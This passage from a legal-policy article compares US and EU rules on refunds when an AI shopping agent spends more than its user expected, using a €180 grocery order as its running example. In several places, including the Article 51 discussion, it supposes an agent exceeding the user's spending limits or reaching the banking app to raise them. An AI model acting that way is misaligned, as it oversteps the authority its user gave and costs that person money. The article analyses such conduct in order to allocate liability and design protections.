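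The first condition is harder to apply, because an agent's purchase can involve two approvals. For example, a shopper might tell an agent to reorder groceries without naming an amount, and the agent might later accept a basket at exactly €180. The refund is available if the shopper's instruction counts as the authorization, since it named no exact amount, but not if the agent's acceptance does. The first reading suits the purpose of the rule better, because the shopper never saw the €180 price. But courts may treat the agent as the shopper's tool, as many lawyers expect them to do in contract disputes. The agent's acceptance would then count as the shopper's own, which would bind the shopper to the seller and also rule out a refund from the bank.

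A maximum is not an exact amount, so a shopper who approved "up to €200" could still meet the first condition. The second would be harder to meet, because a shopper who allowed €200 can't easily claim that a charge of €180 was a surprise. A shopper who sets a generous maximum can therefore lose a refund that a vaguer approval would have allowed.

### The Payment Services Regulation

The draft Payment Services Regulation, which awaits the European Parliament's vote, would replace these rules. Berryman reports that the chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May she would recommend accepting the text unamended. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the Regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months after that. Even if Parliament approves it early in 2027, the existing directive will govern refunds until about the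 end of 2028.

The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps both conditions and the eight-week period but gives banks 15 business days to respond instead of ten. Consumers also get an unconditional refund for direct debits during those eight weeks, so a shopper who pays that way doesn't have to prove that €180 was unreasonable. A bank's contract can exclude the refund if the payer authorized the payment directly with the bank. An agent provider that sets up standing permissions through the bank could therefore leave its users with less protection than they would have with an ordinary subscription.

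A new rule on spending limits may help more than the refund. Under Article 51, banks must let customers set a limit for each payment method, either per transaction or over a period, and must refuse any payment that exceeds it. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has shortened or switched off this delay. A shopper could give the agent its own card with a weekly limit of €80. The bank would then refuse the €180 order, as well as a second €60 order in the same week. With the delay on, an agent that gained access to the banking app couldn't raise the limit and spend the money immediately.

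A limit that the shopper gives only to the agent is less reliable. Suppose the shopper had told the agent never to spend more than €100. Under Article 49, a payment is unauthorized if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. The shopper can argue that they consented only to spending up to €100. If that is right, the bank would normally owe a refund by the end of the next business day. But the bank can argue that the shopper consented to the agent's use of the card, and that it never knew about the limit.

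The rules on evidence favor the shopper. The bank has to prove that the shopper authorized the payment, and a successful security check isn't necessarily enough. The bank must also invite the shopper to explain what happened, so the shopper can produce the record of the €100 limit. But a shopper who was grossly negligent in protecting their passwords can lose the refund, and a bank might accuse someone of this if they pasted their passwords into an unfamiliar agent.

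An agent's provider could also be regulated as a payment company. Ashurst, a law firm, asks whether a provider whose agent starts payments from bank accounts needs authorization as a payment initiation service. Under the Council's text, such a service may not change the amount or payee of a transaction, and must prove that the payment was authorized for its own part in the transaction. If it is liable for an unauthorized payment, it must compensate the bank that refunded the customer. The shopper would then get a refund from their own bank, and the bank and the provider would settle who bears the loss.

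### The grocery order under both systems

The table assumes that the shopper never agreed to €180 in advance, except where it says so.

| How the payment happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid by card at the shop's checkout | The shopper bears the $180 | Full refund if the shopper's open instruction counts as the authorization, otherwise none |
| The shop charged a card for a regular order under a standing permission | The shopper bears the $180, but should have had notice if it was a debit card | Full refund if the shopper can show that €180 was unreasonable |
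| The shop collected the money by direct debit | The shopper bears the $180, but should have had notice if the payments were regular | Full refund on request within eight weeks |
| The agent ordered a bank transfer | The shopper bears the $180 | No refund under Article 76 |
| The shopper personally confirmed the exact amount | The shopper bears the $180 | No refund, except for a direct debit |
| The shopper had already told the bank to stop the agent's payments | Unauthorized, so the shopper's loss is limited | Unauthorized, so the bank normally refunds it |

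The two systems produce the same result when the shopper saw and confirmed the price, and nearly the same result once the shopper has withdrawn the agent's authority. They differ mainly when the shopper left the amount open and the shop collected the payment.

A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the grocery order. If the shopper owes the shop €180 under the contract of sale, the shop can still demand it. But the shop has to pursue the shopper for the money, and many shops won't do that over one delivery.

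### Statements from 2026

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, asked how the rules need to adapt to payments by agents, and whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The answers could also affect Britain's refund conditions, which are the same as those in the EU directive. In the US, Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the national standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. Such a standard would make the user's instruction easier to prove, but under Regulation E, proof of a $60 limit doesn't help a consumer who handed over the card.

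The law firm Freshfields (2026) finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests that regulators might look to authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers up to £85,000 for such domestic payments, even though the customer authorized them. This is a useful precedent for refunding an authorized payment, but in the fraud cases the money went to a criminal, whereas the grocery shop delivered €180 of food.

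PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity verification company Nametag, says that banks treat purchases by an authorized agent as the customer's responsibility. Painter doesn't speak for a bank, but his account matches the American rules. Kiplinger also names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. Cardholders should check which agents and mistakes that protection covers, since it may treat a wrong item differently from an overpriced basket.

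### Who should bear an unexpected charge

The American approach puts the loss on the person who delegated. That person chose the helper and could have set a limit, while the bank saw only a valid card and an amount. The rule is also easy to apply and hard to abuse. If private instructions counted, a shopper could send a friend to buy $180 of groceries, keep them, and then tell the bank the friend was supposed to spend $60.

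This reasoning works best for the family members and co-workers in the official comments. The consumer knows them, can judge whether to trust them with a card, and can ask them to repay the $120. A consumer knows far less about how often an AI agent misreads a calendar. The provider is more likely to know, and could make the agent check with the consumer whenever an order costs twice the usual amount.

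The European approach protects the payer's reasonable expectations. The consumer doesn't have to find out whether the shop, the agent or its provider made the mistake. In an ordinary subscription, this also rightly puts pressure on the shop, which decides how much to charge and can warn the customer first. The argument is weaker when an agent filled the basket, since the shop may have had no reason to suspect a problem. Commercial law often protects outsiders who act in good faith, and a full refund can leave such a shop trying to recover payment for food that has already been eaten.

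Reasonable expectation is also a poor test for gradual overspending. If a €60 order grows by 10 percent a week, it passes €180 after 12 weeks without a sudden jump. By then, the shopper's spending history makes the latest bill look normal. A fixed limit of €80 would have caught the overspending after four weekly increases, when the order reached about €88.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) opposes making providers pay for every unexpected result, sharing the concern that this could make agents too expensive. It also opposes making users bear the risk of every technically permitted payment, because then they won't trust agents. Wagman would decide in advance who bears the loss, based on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Similarly, when the card industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear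 certain losses from counterfeit cards.

Protecting grocery shoppers from overspending by an agent need not be expensive. If one order in 200 overshoots by $120, the average loss is 60 cents an order, which a provider could cover in its fee or insure. The provider could refund the $120, leaving the shopper to pay the $60 they expected to spend, and the shop would keep its money. The provider would then have a reason to make the mistake rarer, and the shopper would still have a reason to set a limit, because they would remain responsible for any order within it.
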